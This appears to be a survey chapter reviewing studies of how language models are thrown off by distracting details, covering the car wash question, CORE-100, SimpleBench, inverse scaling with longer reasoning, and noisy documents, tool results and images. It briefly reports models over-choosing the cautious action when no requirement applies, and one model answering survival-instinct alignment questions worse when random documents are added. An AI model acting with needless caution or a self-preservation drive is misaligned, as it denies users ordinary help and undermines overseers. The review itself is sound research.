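Li and colleagues also changed parts of the car wash question. They blanked out the distance, made it vaguer ("not far from my home") or changed it to 100 kilometers. Each change moved every model towards driving. Changing the goal in the same three ways, for example from getting the car washed to buying a coffee, had smaller effects, which sometimes favored walking and sometimes driving.

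How much more the distance matters than the goal depends heavily on the replacement text. In Qwen3.5-27B, changing the distance had 9.2 times the effect of changing the goal when the new text contradicted the old, but only 1.2 times when it was vaguer. Changing 100 meters to 100 kilometers is also an extreme edit. Li and colleagues therefore treat these results as a rough indication and rely mainly on the distance curves.

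The weak effect of the goal also raises a doubt about those curves. A model that understood why the car was needed should favor walking much more once the goal is to buy coffee. But the edited question still gives a car wash as the destination, and the words "car wash" may make driving more likely whatever the person wants to do there. This association could explain part of the gap between the car wash and coffee shop curves. If so, two associations are competing, and the model may not have worked out that the car is needed at all.

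### Questions where the requirement no longer applies

A cleaner control changes only the fact that creates the requirement. For CORE-100, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by at most a few words. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp reverses the sensible choice because the lamp is light enough to carry. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version.

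They call the option that respects the requirement the constraint-heavy action. Selectivity is the difference between how often a model chooses it when the requirement applies and how often it does so when the requirement is gone:

selectivity = p(constraint-heavy action | requirement applies) − p(constraint-heavy action | requirement removed)

A model that always chooses the constraint-heavy action gets every question right when the requirement applies, but its selectivity is zero.

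| Model | Chosen when the requirement applies | Chosen when it is removed | Selectivity | Correct when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | not reported |

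The last column covers the 16 scenarios that, like the car wash, require an object to be at the destination. Several models still failed many of these in July 2026, even though they rarely missed other kinds of requirements.

Overall, all ten models acted on absent requirements more often than they missed ones that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but it acted on an absent one 18% of the time. The models may have learned to prefer the cautious choice. A strong pull towards the convenient option can't explain these errors, because that option was correct. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

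### Prompts that bring out the requirement

Jo tested whether a better prompt would help Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash question. One prompt used STAR, a method for answering job interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result. Another described a user named Sarah, who was at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway. Jo ran each version 20 times with the car wash 100 meters away.

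| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0 of 20 |
| Role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about Sarah | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts about Sarah | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The "task" step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 successes with STAR, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash or something similar. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there. Writing down that the car has to get there makes the model more likely to conclude "drive."

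In a second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the short STAR prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100. Jo then placed the same STAR instructions inside the prompt of InterviewMate, a job interview coaching product. This prompt had more than 60 lines, including instructions to lead with specifics and use 30 to 60 words for most answers. The model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one candidate's profile and 6 times out of 20 with another's.

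Jo argues that the longer prompt made the model state its conclusion before reasoning. In one separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then identified while going through the STAR steps that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving. But in the 20 runs, all of which failed, the model never mentioned that the car had to be there, even after answering. So a premature conclusion can't be the whole explanation. The word limit and the role of a job candidate may have kept the model from working through the steps properly.

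Each study tested one Claude model on one question. The second did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it doesn't show how much of the perfect score came from the prompt. Neither study includes a version of the question in which walking is correct, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card, so a prompt that made the model always say "drive" would have scored just as well. The task statements suggest, however, that STAR did more than this.

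On CORE-100, which does include such versions, prompting helped much less. Li and colleagues tested four models with three prompts, including one that asked the model to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 model-prompt combinations reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek-R1 acted on absent requirements 31 percentage points more often, while its accuracy when the requirement applied hardly changed.

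### Whether the question is fair

The question doesn't say where the car is. If the car is already at the car wash, walking is the right answer. A cooperative reader might also assume that anyone who asks whether to walk or drive could do either, and so look for a situation in which walking makes sense. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* suggests that wrong answers to an intentionally murky question shouldn't be surprising.

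Jo's prompt about Sarah tests whether the missing location caused the wrong answers. It stated that the car was in her driveway, but the model still told her to walk in 14 of 20 runs. The models' reasons don't fit that explanation well either. Jo estimates that about 70% of the wrong answers focused on the short distance and 20% on benefits such as saving fuel. In the other 10%, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

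Stating the requirement raises accuracy more than giving facts that imply it. When Li and colleagues added clauses saying, for example, that the couch was too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the color of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. The model could evidently use the requirement but often failed to infer it when it was left unstated.

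The original question is less obvious to people than its popularity suggests. Opper had the polling company Rapidata put it to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving, the correct answer. Respondents chose between two buttons and had no reason to think for long, so some of the wrong answers were probably careless. The trained raters for CORE-100 chose the intended answer 96% of the time when a requirement applied, which suggests that attentive readers usually notice the requirement in such questions.

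Some related questions are faulty. The intended answer to the flat-tire question is to drive to the tire shop, but driving on a flat tire can damage the wheel, and walking over to ask for help is sensible. Li and colleagues themselves list driving on a flat tire as an example of an action whose precondition isn't met. The flat-tire results therefore deserve little weight, but the car wash and gas station results don't depend on them.

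Models also fail on other questions of this kind. The eight models tested on *BrainBench* averaged 40% on five such questions, including whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 meters away to have a boat repaired. The benchmark has no formal human baseline. In a broader set by Li and colleagues, 14 models averaged 61.5% on questions that required an object to be present and between 82% and 93% on questions with other kinds of requirements. On 19 scenarios written with cues of different strengths, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one, as the competition explanation predicts.

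Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions that ask for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each includes numbers that suggest a calculation. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized the problem and declined to go along with it only 54.8% of the time. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the questions and kept those that a strong model got wrong, so this result doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

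Models did worse on questions with more numbers, but those questions may also have differed in other ways. The researchers also asked four models directly about the facts they had failed to act on, without the misleading task, and more than 90% of the answers were correct. However, the researchers repeated only questions on which the model had noticed the problem and complied anyway, so this result is only weak evidence about cases in which the model noticed nothing.

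The original car wash question is now also a poor test because models may already know it. An IBM researcher quoted in the company's article says that models have learned it from the internet, and Claude Fable 5's remark about a classic trick question suggests that it had seen something similar. Newly written questions are more informative. When Li and colleagues asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the ten models they tested chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

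## Whether larger models and longer reasoning help

If a newer model correctly answers the car wash question that an older one got wrong, the reason may be its larger size, better training, or longer reasoning before answering. New models often differ from old ones in all three ways, so a higher score doesn't show which change helped. Size had no consistent effect in earlier tests. Larger models did worse when a question redefined π, but conflicting colour words hurt the largest models in CogBattery about as much as they hurt people. *The Riddle Riddle* tested no models with extended reasoning, so it gives no evidence about whether longer reasoning helps.

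### Rising scores on SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. According to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, the questions cover space and time, social intelligence, and wording meant to trick the reader. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reports that the test has 213 questions with six options each and that a score is the average of five attempts. The prompt describes the model as always picking "the most realistic answer", which may discourage it from treating a question as a routine calculation.

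OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard in November 2025 with 76.4%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 81.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was second with 79.6%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. On September 8, 2026, the browser company Tabbit recorded scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra (*SimpleBench*, 2026).

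The human score of 83.7% comes from only nine people, who each answered 25 random questions. Even if all nine were equally good, 225 answers would leave a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Differences between people make the real margin wider, and nine volunteers may not be typical of the public. The best models' scores of 81.9% and 86.6% are therefore not clearly different from the human score.

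The November 2025 leaderboard includes a few pairs of models that differ mainly in one respect.

| Main difference | Models compared | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B | 19.9%, 23.0% |
| Newer training | DeepSeek V3, its March 2025 version | 18.9%, 27.2% |
| Training to reason | DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 18.9%, 30.9% |
| More reasoning effort | o1 at medium effort, o1 at high effort | 36.7%, 40.1% |
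| Thinking mode | Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it, with it | 44.9%, 46.4% |

The two changes in training made the largest differences. The Llama model with nearly six times as many parameters scored about 3 points higher than the smaller one, although the smaller model was slightly newer, which may have narrowed the gap. More reasoning effort raised o1's score by the equivalent of about seven questions, which could be luck. These few comparisons suggest that the rise in scores since 2024 came more from changes in how developers train models than from longer reasoning on each question.

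SimpleBench doesn't pair its questions with ordinary versions, so it can't show how much of the rise in scores comes from resisting tricks. A model could also improve by learning more about physical objects or social situations.

### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Models write longer answers to hard questions, and they also get those questions wrong more often. Suppose a model answers 95% of easy questions correctly in 500 tokens, and 50% of hard ones in 4,000. Its long answers will be wrong ten times as often as its short ones. But if it had to answer the hard questions in 500 tokens, it might get even more of them wrong.

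Comparing several answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but a mistake may still be what makes an answer long. A model that makes an early mistake may run into a contradiction, start again and write a much longer answer. Shortening that answer would not have prevented the mistake.

To test whether longer reasoning causes errors, researchers have to control its length. They can give a model the same questions under different reasoning limits, set without regard to how each attempt is going. One method is to ask the model for more or less reasoning, though asking for more may also suggest that the question is hard. Another is to stop the model partway and make it answer. If that answer is right but the model gets the question wrong when allowed to continue, the extra reasoning caused the error.

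### Counting an apple and an orange

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for questions on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. (Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering.) One of their questions begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The other questions use different pairs, such as a fork and a spoon, and the answer is always 2. The researchers inserted one to five distractors before the final question, either numerical statements, such as probabilities, or snippets of Python code that suggest another way to count. They generated 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

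The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two main ways. For requested length, they gave most models a token allowance in the prompt, along with a phrase such as "think harder", and told them to use all of it. They ran OpenAI's models at low, medium or high effort instead. For natural length, they set no allowance, sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy at each rank.

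| Model | More reasoning requested | Longer of its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| OpenAI o3-mini and o3 | Nearly perfect throughout | Nearly perfect, with a slight fall for o3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | Slightly more accurate with several distractors | Less accurate with several distractors, but still above 92% |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | More accurate with a little reasoning, then level | Less accurate |
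| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | Much less accurate |

On questions with numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. This happened both when the researchers requested more reasoning and when they compared its shorter and longer answers, so longer reasoning probably caused some of its errors. With five of these distractors, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. But R1 showed no such decline when the researchers requested more reasoning, so its long answers may mostly have been attempts that had already gone wrong.

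The instruction to use every token could have caused the decline in the Claude models by pushing them to find more to say. Gema and colleagues checked this with a prompt that set a token budget but said the model didn't have to use it all. The Claude models still became less accurate as they reasoned longer. Sonnet 3.7 declined even with one distractor, and the two newer models only with several.

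On a set of 200 logic puzzles, the relationship between reasoning length and accuracy depended on whether the researchers requested more reasoning. Each puzzle requires the model to work out which person has which property from a list of clues. When the length was left to the models, all nine were less accurate in their longer answers. When the researchers requested more reasoning, the Claude models and o3-mini generally became more accurate, and most of the others showed no clear trend. The longest answers given without such a request contained a lot of second-guessing, often as the model tried to resolve a contradiction. Long answers to these puzzles therefore seem to be more a result of the model's difficulties than their cause.

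#### Differences between model families

Gema and colleagues conclude that Claude models become more distracted as they reason longer, while OpenAI's reasoning models resist distractors but overfit to familiar kinds of problem. The results fit the claim about Claude, but the claim about OpenAI's models holds only for numerical distractors, not for Python code. With code distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from near-perfect to about 80% as it reasoned longer. The code distracted o3 from the start. Its accuracy rose with more reasoning but stayed below Opus 4's, even after Opus 4's had fallen.

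To test the effect of familiar problems, the researchers wrote 812 questions that resemble famous paradoxes. The birthday paradox is that a group of 23 people has a 50.7% chance of including two with the same birthday. In the researchers' version, a room of n people has that same chance of a shared birthday, but the question is how many rooms there are, and the answer is 1.

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often began by naming the paradox, then tried to apply its complicated solution. Both became less accurate as the researchers asked for more reasoning. Their use of the paradox's solution is good evidence of copying, because its steps have nothing to do with counting rooms. It also means that overfitting to familiar problems isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

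The evidence about o3 is less direct because OpenAI doesn't reveal its full reasoning. o3 became more accurate when the researchers added distractors to the paradox questions. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra material made the paradox harder to recognize, so o3 focused on the simple question. The other models also tended to improve, though less. The explanation is plausible because accuracy should have fallen if distractors only added confusion. A version of the questions with the same numbers but no resemblance to a paradox would test it better.

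#### Questions on which longer reasoning did no harm

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 problems from GSM8K and two similar benchmarks, as well as the GSM-IC questions whose distractors looked most relevant. Accuracy hardly changed with the length of reasoning. But the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems, so the test doesn't show what much longer reasoning would do.

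A bias that grows with model size doesn't necessarily grow with reasoning time. On the tasks from McKenzie and colleagues' contest, where larger models had done worse, the same three models mostly did as well or better with more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on the questions that redefine symbols, and all three improved at repeating a sentence without correcting its mistakes. The only clear loss was on giving a famous quote an unusual ending, where Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, though longer reasoning didn't lower its accuracy further.

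The kind of distractor also mattered. Remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy on the counting questions by at most about 2 points, even though one of them stated that 90% of models agreed there were 4 items. The harmful distractors gave the model something to work out, such as a probability or the output of a program. Gema and colleagues noticed that models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use all the information. A cooperative reader might also look for a use for every detail, but should answer 2 after finding no use for the distractors.

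Models that reason for longer can also give too much weight to details that merely sound relevant. In another test, models predicted students' grades from facts such as how much each student studied, slept and exercised. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Including 8 or 16 example students with their real grades in the prompt removed this decline in accuracy for every model except o3-mini.

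### The infertile rabbits

In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, each pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month from its second month onwards, so the number of pairs is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model generated the literal interpretation but rejected it as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and went back to the Fibonacci numbers.

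The rabbit problem is one of 80 edited puzzles based on ten familiar ideas. Jang and colleagues also edited 34 mathematics problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, and 50 from the MATH500 benchmark. GPT-4o-mini generated five edits for each original. o4-mini then filtered out edits that were invalid, unsolvable or too similar to the original, and a person with mathematical training checked the rest.

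The researchers compared pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. Some pairs are separate models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, which may also differ in size and training. The other pairs are more informative because they compare the same model with its thinking mode on and off. The table shows their accuracy over 16 attempts at each question.

| Model | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on | AIME, off | AIME, on | MATH500, off | MATH500, on |
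|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% | 47.1% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% | 53.5% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% | 49.8% | 48.0% |

The effect of thinking varied widely between models. It lowered the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 14 to 31 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 20 points on the puzzles but only about 4 on the mathematics, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed on the puzzles. The 80 puzzles come from only ten ideas, so they give less independent evidence than 80 unrelated puzzles would.

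The paper emphasizes a different score, which counts only attempts in which the model appeared to understand the edited question:

accuracy after understanding = correct attempts that showed understanding ÷ all attempts that showed understanding

GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for understanding by checking whether its first 15 paragraphs contained any step similar to the correct solution. This favours models that write short answers, because if an answer has fewer than 15 paragraphs, the check covers all of it and the score depends partly on whether the model solved the problem. On the puzzles, the reasoning model QwQ-32B was right more often than Qwen2.5-32B (38.4% against 30.2%) but scored slightly lower on understanding (39.1% against 40.9%). The accuracy figures in the table avoid this bias.

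#### Cutting the reasoning short

Jang and colleagues also tested whether reasoning itself lowered accuracy. They stopped Qwen3-32B after a set number of tokens, added a sentence saying time was limited, and made it answer. They did the same with the original AIME problems.

| Reasoning limit | Edited AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
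| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

More reasoning raised accuracy on the original questions but lowered it on the edited versions. On the MATH500 problems, removing a 2,000-token limit also raised accuracy on the originals, from 68.0% to 85.5%, and lowered it on the edited versions, from 42.0% to 30.6%. Because the researchers set the limits, difficult questions or bad attempts can't explain the decline. Either the model moved away from good answers as it kept reasoning, or the answer key was wrong.

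Some of the keys are wrong. Jang and colleagues print six of the edited mathematics problems as samples, and three have faulty answers:

- One asks for every x that makes (x² + 2x + 1) ÷ (x² − 1) equal to 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- Another uses the digits 1 to 9 once each for the letters a to i, with a to f forming a run of six consecutive numbers. It asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) ÷ ghi. The key gives 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6) ÷ (7 × 8 × 9) is only 1/84.
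- A third asks for the least value of a + b, where b can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be closer to 1.

If an answer key contains a mistake, a quick answer may repeat it, while a model that reasons long enough to notice it is marked wrong. If half of the edited mathematics problems have such faults, their results are weak evidence about stubbornness. The drop in Qwen3's puzzle scores is better evidence, because the puzzles are simpler and probably have fewer errors. But even the puzzles have questionable keys. In one sample, the key gives one as the fewest inspections needed to find a scroll whose position is already known, though zero is also reasonable.

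#### Suspected mistakes and extra effort

The reasoning model noticed the word "permanently" but rejected the condition, as a person might after deciding that the question contained a mistake. In another example, the question stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and the model took the statement for a typo.

Jang and colleagues tried three hints in the prompt for Qwen3-32B, stating that the question had no typing errors and that the model should follow the instructions. Accuracy on the edited AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the hint. The best hint recovered about as much accuracy as turning off thinking, which suggests that a good part of this model's loss comes from treating the edits as mistakes. That estimate is rough because the test had only 34 problems.

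More reasoning did help o4-mini. Its accuracy on the edited MATH500 problems rose from 26.5% at low effort to 38.5% at high effort. On the AIME problems, its accuracy rose from 19.1% at low effort to 25.0% at medium, then fell to 22.8% at high. The o4-mini scores in the paper's main comparison match those at low effort, so they understate the accuracy the model could reach. Malek and colleagues also found that reasoning models such as o3 were among the best on edited puzzles, although those models differed from the others in more than reasoning time.

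Size made little difference in this study once models were moderately large. Without extended reasoning, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 51.5%, 48.5% and 45.8% on the edited AIME problems, differences small enough to be due to chance. The version with 1.5 billion scored only 24.6%. Qwen3-235B did no better overall than Qwen3-32B, but it uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so the comparison is a poor test of size.

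### Easy questions for the models of 2026

Most of the models in these two studies date from early 2025. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Some questions require the model to manipulate symbols by a rule and ignore their meaning, and others require it to follow an instruction that goes against its usual way of answering. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers kept a family's starting question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

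The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter form of macro accuracy, which required consistent success across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. The average for these models then fell to 85.8%.

Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Longer reasoning therefore usually helps current models on easy written questions. The average gain could still hide losses on famous puzzles with an altered premise, where Jang and colleagues found the largest losses.

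## Distracting material in documents, tool results and images

Outside puzzles, models often work with much more text than a single question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection for documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. An agent, a model that takes actions with tools, also receives whatever those tools return. Much of this material is irrelevant, and nobody wrote it with the question in mind.

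The defence that a cooperative reader expects every detail to matter is weaker for search results, because someone who hands them over doesn't imply that each one is useful. Search engines pick documents that resemble the question, so a document that looks relevant may still deserve checking, but it is a mistake to rely on it if it doesn't answer the question.

### Random documents, old chats and hard negatives

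In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material to 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets. Three datasets require the model to find answers in documents, and three test reasoning in mathematics, science and logic. Three are multiple-choice alignment tests for social bias and for signs of self-awareness or a survival instinct. In the last two, the model uses tools to serve retail and airline customers.

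The researchers tested each question alone and with three kinds of distractor: random documents, random conversations between other users and a chatbot, and hard negatives, which look relevant but don't help answer the question. Some hard negatives came from the document datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. Language models, not people, checked that the distractors neither changed the answer nor gave it away.

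The table gives the plain average of each model's 11 scores.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2% | 74.2% | 67.3% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8% | 64.3% | 65.8% | 57.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4% | 65.6% | 61.0% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 67.3% | 60.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5% | 54.4% | 53.8% | 40.5% |
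| Qwen3-4B | 62.7% | 49.0% | 51.4% | 40.3% |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's outputs | 48.5% | 36.2% | 37.2% | 26.8% |

Hard negatives lowered these averages by 16 to 23 points, and random documents by 6 to 14. The paper reports a drop of up to 80% because it uses the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A single score near zero pulls this mean down sharply. With hard negatives, the small Llama model scored 0.8% on the retail task, where a model must succeed on repeated attempts to score well. The model's harmonic mean fell from 32.4% to 6.3%. If its retail score had stayed at the original 10.2%, the mean would have been 18.6%.

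The losses also depended on the task. Hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0% to 33.0% on questions that require combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on AIME mathematics problems. A model that has to find its evidence among documents has more chances to pick the wrong document.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text can make a model misaligned, but their main examples come from tests with hard negatives. On the social bias test, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0% to 33.7%. With random documents, the two models still scored 90.0% and 87.0%. Other results support the conclusion better, such as gpt-oss-120b's fall from 84.7% to 49.5% on the survival-instinct questions when the prompt included random documents.

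Giving the models tools such as a search engine and a calculator raised their scores when there were no distractors but lowered them when distractors were present. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely on what their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps.

### Smaller losses with real documents

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models and found much smaller losses. It used 270 questions that people had written about long reports, papers and manuals. The models received the right document alone or with two or four others, which were either similar or random. The similar documents were on the same topic as the right one, and a person checked that they didn't contain the answer. The random documents were similar documents from other questions, so the two sets were close in length and came from the same sources.

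| Model | Right document only | With four random documents | With four similar documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

For GPT-5 mini, similar documents did significantly more harm than random ones when the researchers pooled the results from the tests with two and four documents. For the other two models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Each question relies on a single document, which probably makes it easier to answer despite distracting material than a question that combines several. The models are also newer than those in *Lost in the Noise*, so comparing the results doesn't show whether the type of question or the age of the models matters more.

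*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents after a language model has altered either the user's messages or the results of the agent's tools. The researchers tuned that model's prompt to cause as many failures as possible. GPT-5.2 completed 81% of one set of customer-service tasks normally and 61% with altered tool results. The alterations included failed calls, missing data and false results as well as irrelevant text. Failed calls did the most harm and irrelevant text did relatively little, so the average loss of 20.8% across the benchmark is a poor estimate of how much irrelevant text alone hurts agents.

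### Similarity, longer reasoning and attention

Lee and colleagues sorted distractors into five groups by how closely their meaning resembled the question, to see why some do more harm. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. The models may have been checking whether the similar material was useful.

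However, the groups mix all three kinds of distractor. Hard negatives are similar to the question by design, and they may lower accuracy for other reasons, such as containing a plausible wrong answer. The researchers also conclude that more reasoning lowers accuracy when distractors are present. But they didn't control the length of the reasoning as Gema and colleagues did, so a confusing distractor could have caused both the extra reasoning and the mistakes.

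Lee and colleagues measured attention, or how much a model draws on each earlier token, while Qwen3-4B answered the counting questions with numerical distractors from Gema and colleagues. The model attended far more to the distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the idea that distractors reduce the question's influence on the answer. But a model also has to attend to a sentence to reject it, and a model that is already confused may keep returning to the distractors.

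### Irrelevant remarks in medical questions

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added one irrelevant sentence to each question in a set written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Some of these sentences used a medical term in a joke or figure of speech, and others mentioned a medical detail about someone other than the patient. In one question, a boy with a urinary infection jokes that the plot of his favorite mystery novel is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this remark a crucial hint and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, although it noted that such a virus doesn't typically cause urinary infections.

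GPT-4o treated the joke as a clue from the question writer. Exam questions rarely include a remark for no reason, so the cooperative-reader defence still partly holds here. It would be much weaker in a real consultation, where patients joke and talk about their relatives.

The jokes and figures of speech lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points for proprietary models and 10.9 points for general-purpose open ones. Remarks about other people had almost the same effect. Models that did better on the original questions lost less accuracy. Training on medical text made no consistent difference, and neither did an instruction to ignore irrelevant information.

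In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made a harder version in which each distractor points to a particular wrong answer. For example, "teardrop cells" is a wrong answer to a question about a blood test, and the distractor is that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b write eight candidate distractors for each wrong answer and kept the one that misled the model most. Two doctoral students at a medical school then read 100 of the questions, and neither found any whose correct answer had changed, so it is unlikely that more than about 3% of the whole set has this fault.

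Nine open models lost between 19 and 32 points on these questions but only 7 to 13 points on the earlier set, so choosing the most harmful distractors accounts for much of the difference. Their wrong answers usually moved towards the option the distractor suggested, rather than randomly across the other options.

Llama 3.1 8B described the parrot as a red herring in its reasoning, then used it as a clue anyway. Hong and colleagues compared each sentence with the rest of the case in the model's internal representations. When a distractor changed an answer from right to wrong, it was the worst-fitting sentence 78% to 93% of the time. The representations therefore contained information that could have helped the models reject the distractor, but the distractor influenced the answer more strongly. This supports the competition explanation better than the idea that the models simply misjudged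 the distractor's relevance.

More ordinary irrelevant material affects the best models much less. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest X-ray cases were abnormal and added up to five earlier reports on unrelated matters, such as a knee X-ray. With five reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%.

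None of these three studies shows whether doctors would do better on the same cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did compare models with practicing physicians on decisions about how urgently patients need care. Changes to the patient's gender or the tone of the text affected the models' recommendations more than the physicians'. Those changes differ from adding an irrelevant fact, but they should matter just as little to most of the decisions.

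### Distractors added to images

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to images. They started with 800 questions about charts, diagrams, photographs and other pictures. For 100 of these, people designed a distractor that was accurate, plausible and irrelevant to the answer. For each of the rest, GPT-5.5 wrote an editing instruction based on three similar examples, and an image generator carried it out. People checked every result and kept 506 images, which form Distract-Bench.

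The benchmark compares reasoning models with the models they were built from. Five teams built reasoning models from Qwen2.5-VL, and the table includes two of these. The last two columns show how often the models mentioned the distractor in their right and wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with distractor | Mentions in right answers | Mentions in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
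| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| R1-OneVision (reasoning) | 71.9% | 61.3% | 16.1% | 39.3% |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning) | 82.2% | 69.4% | 21.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 35.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 32.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 13.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 9.1% | 53.4% |

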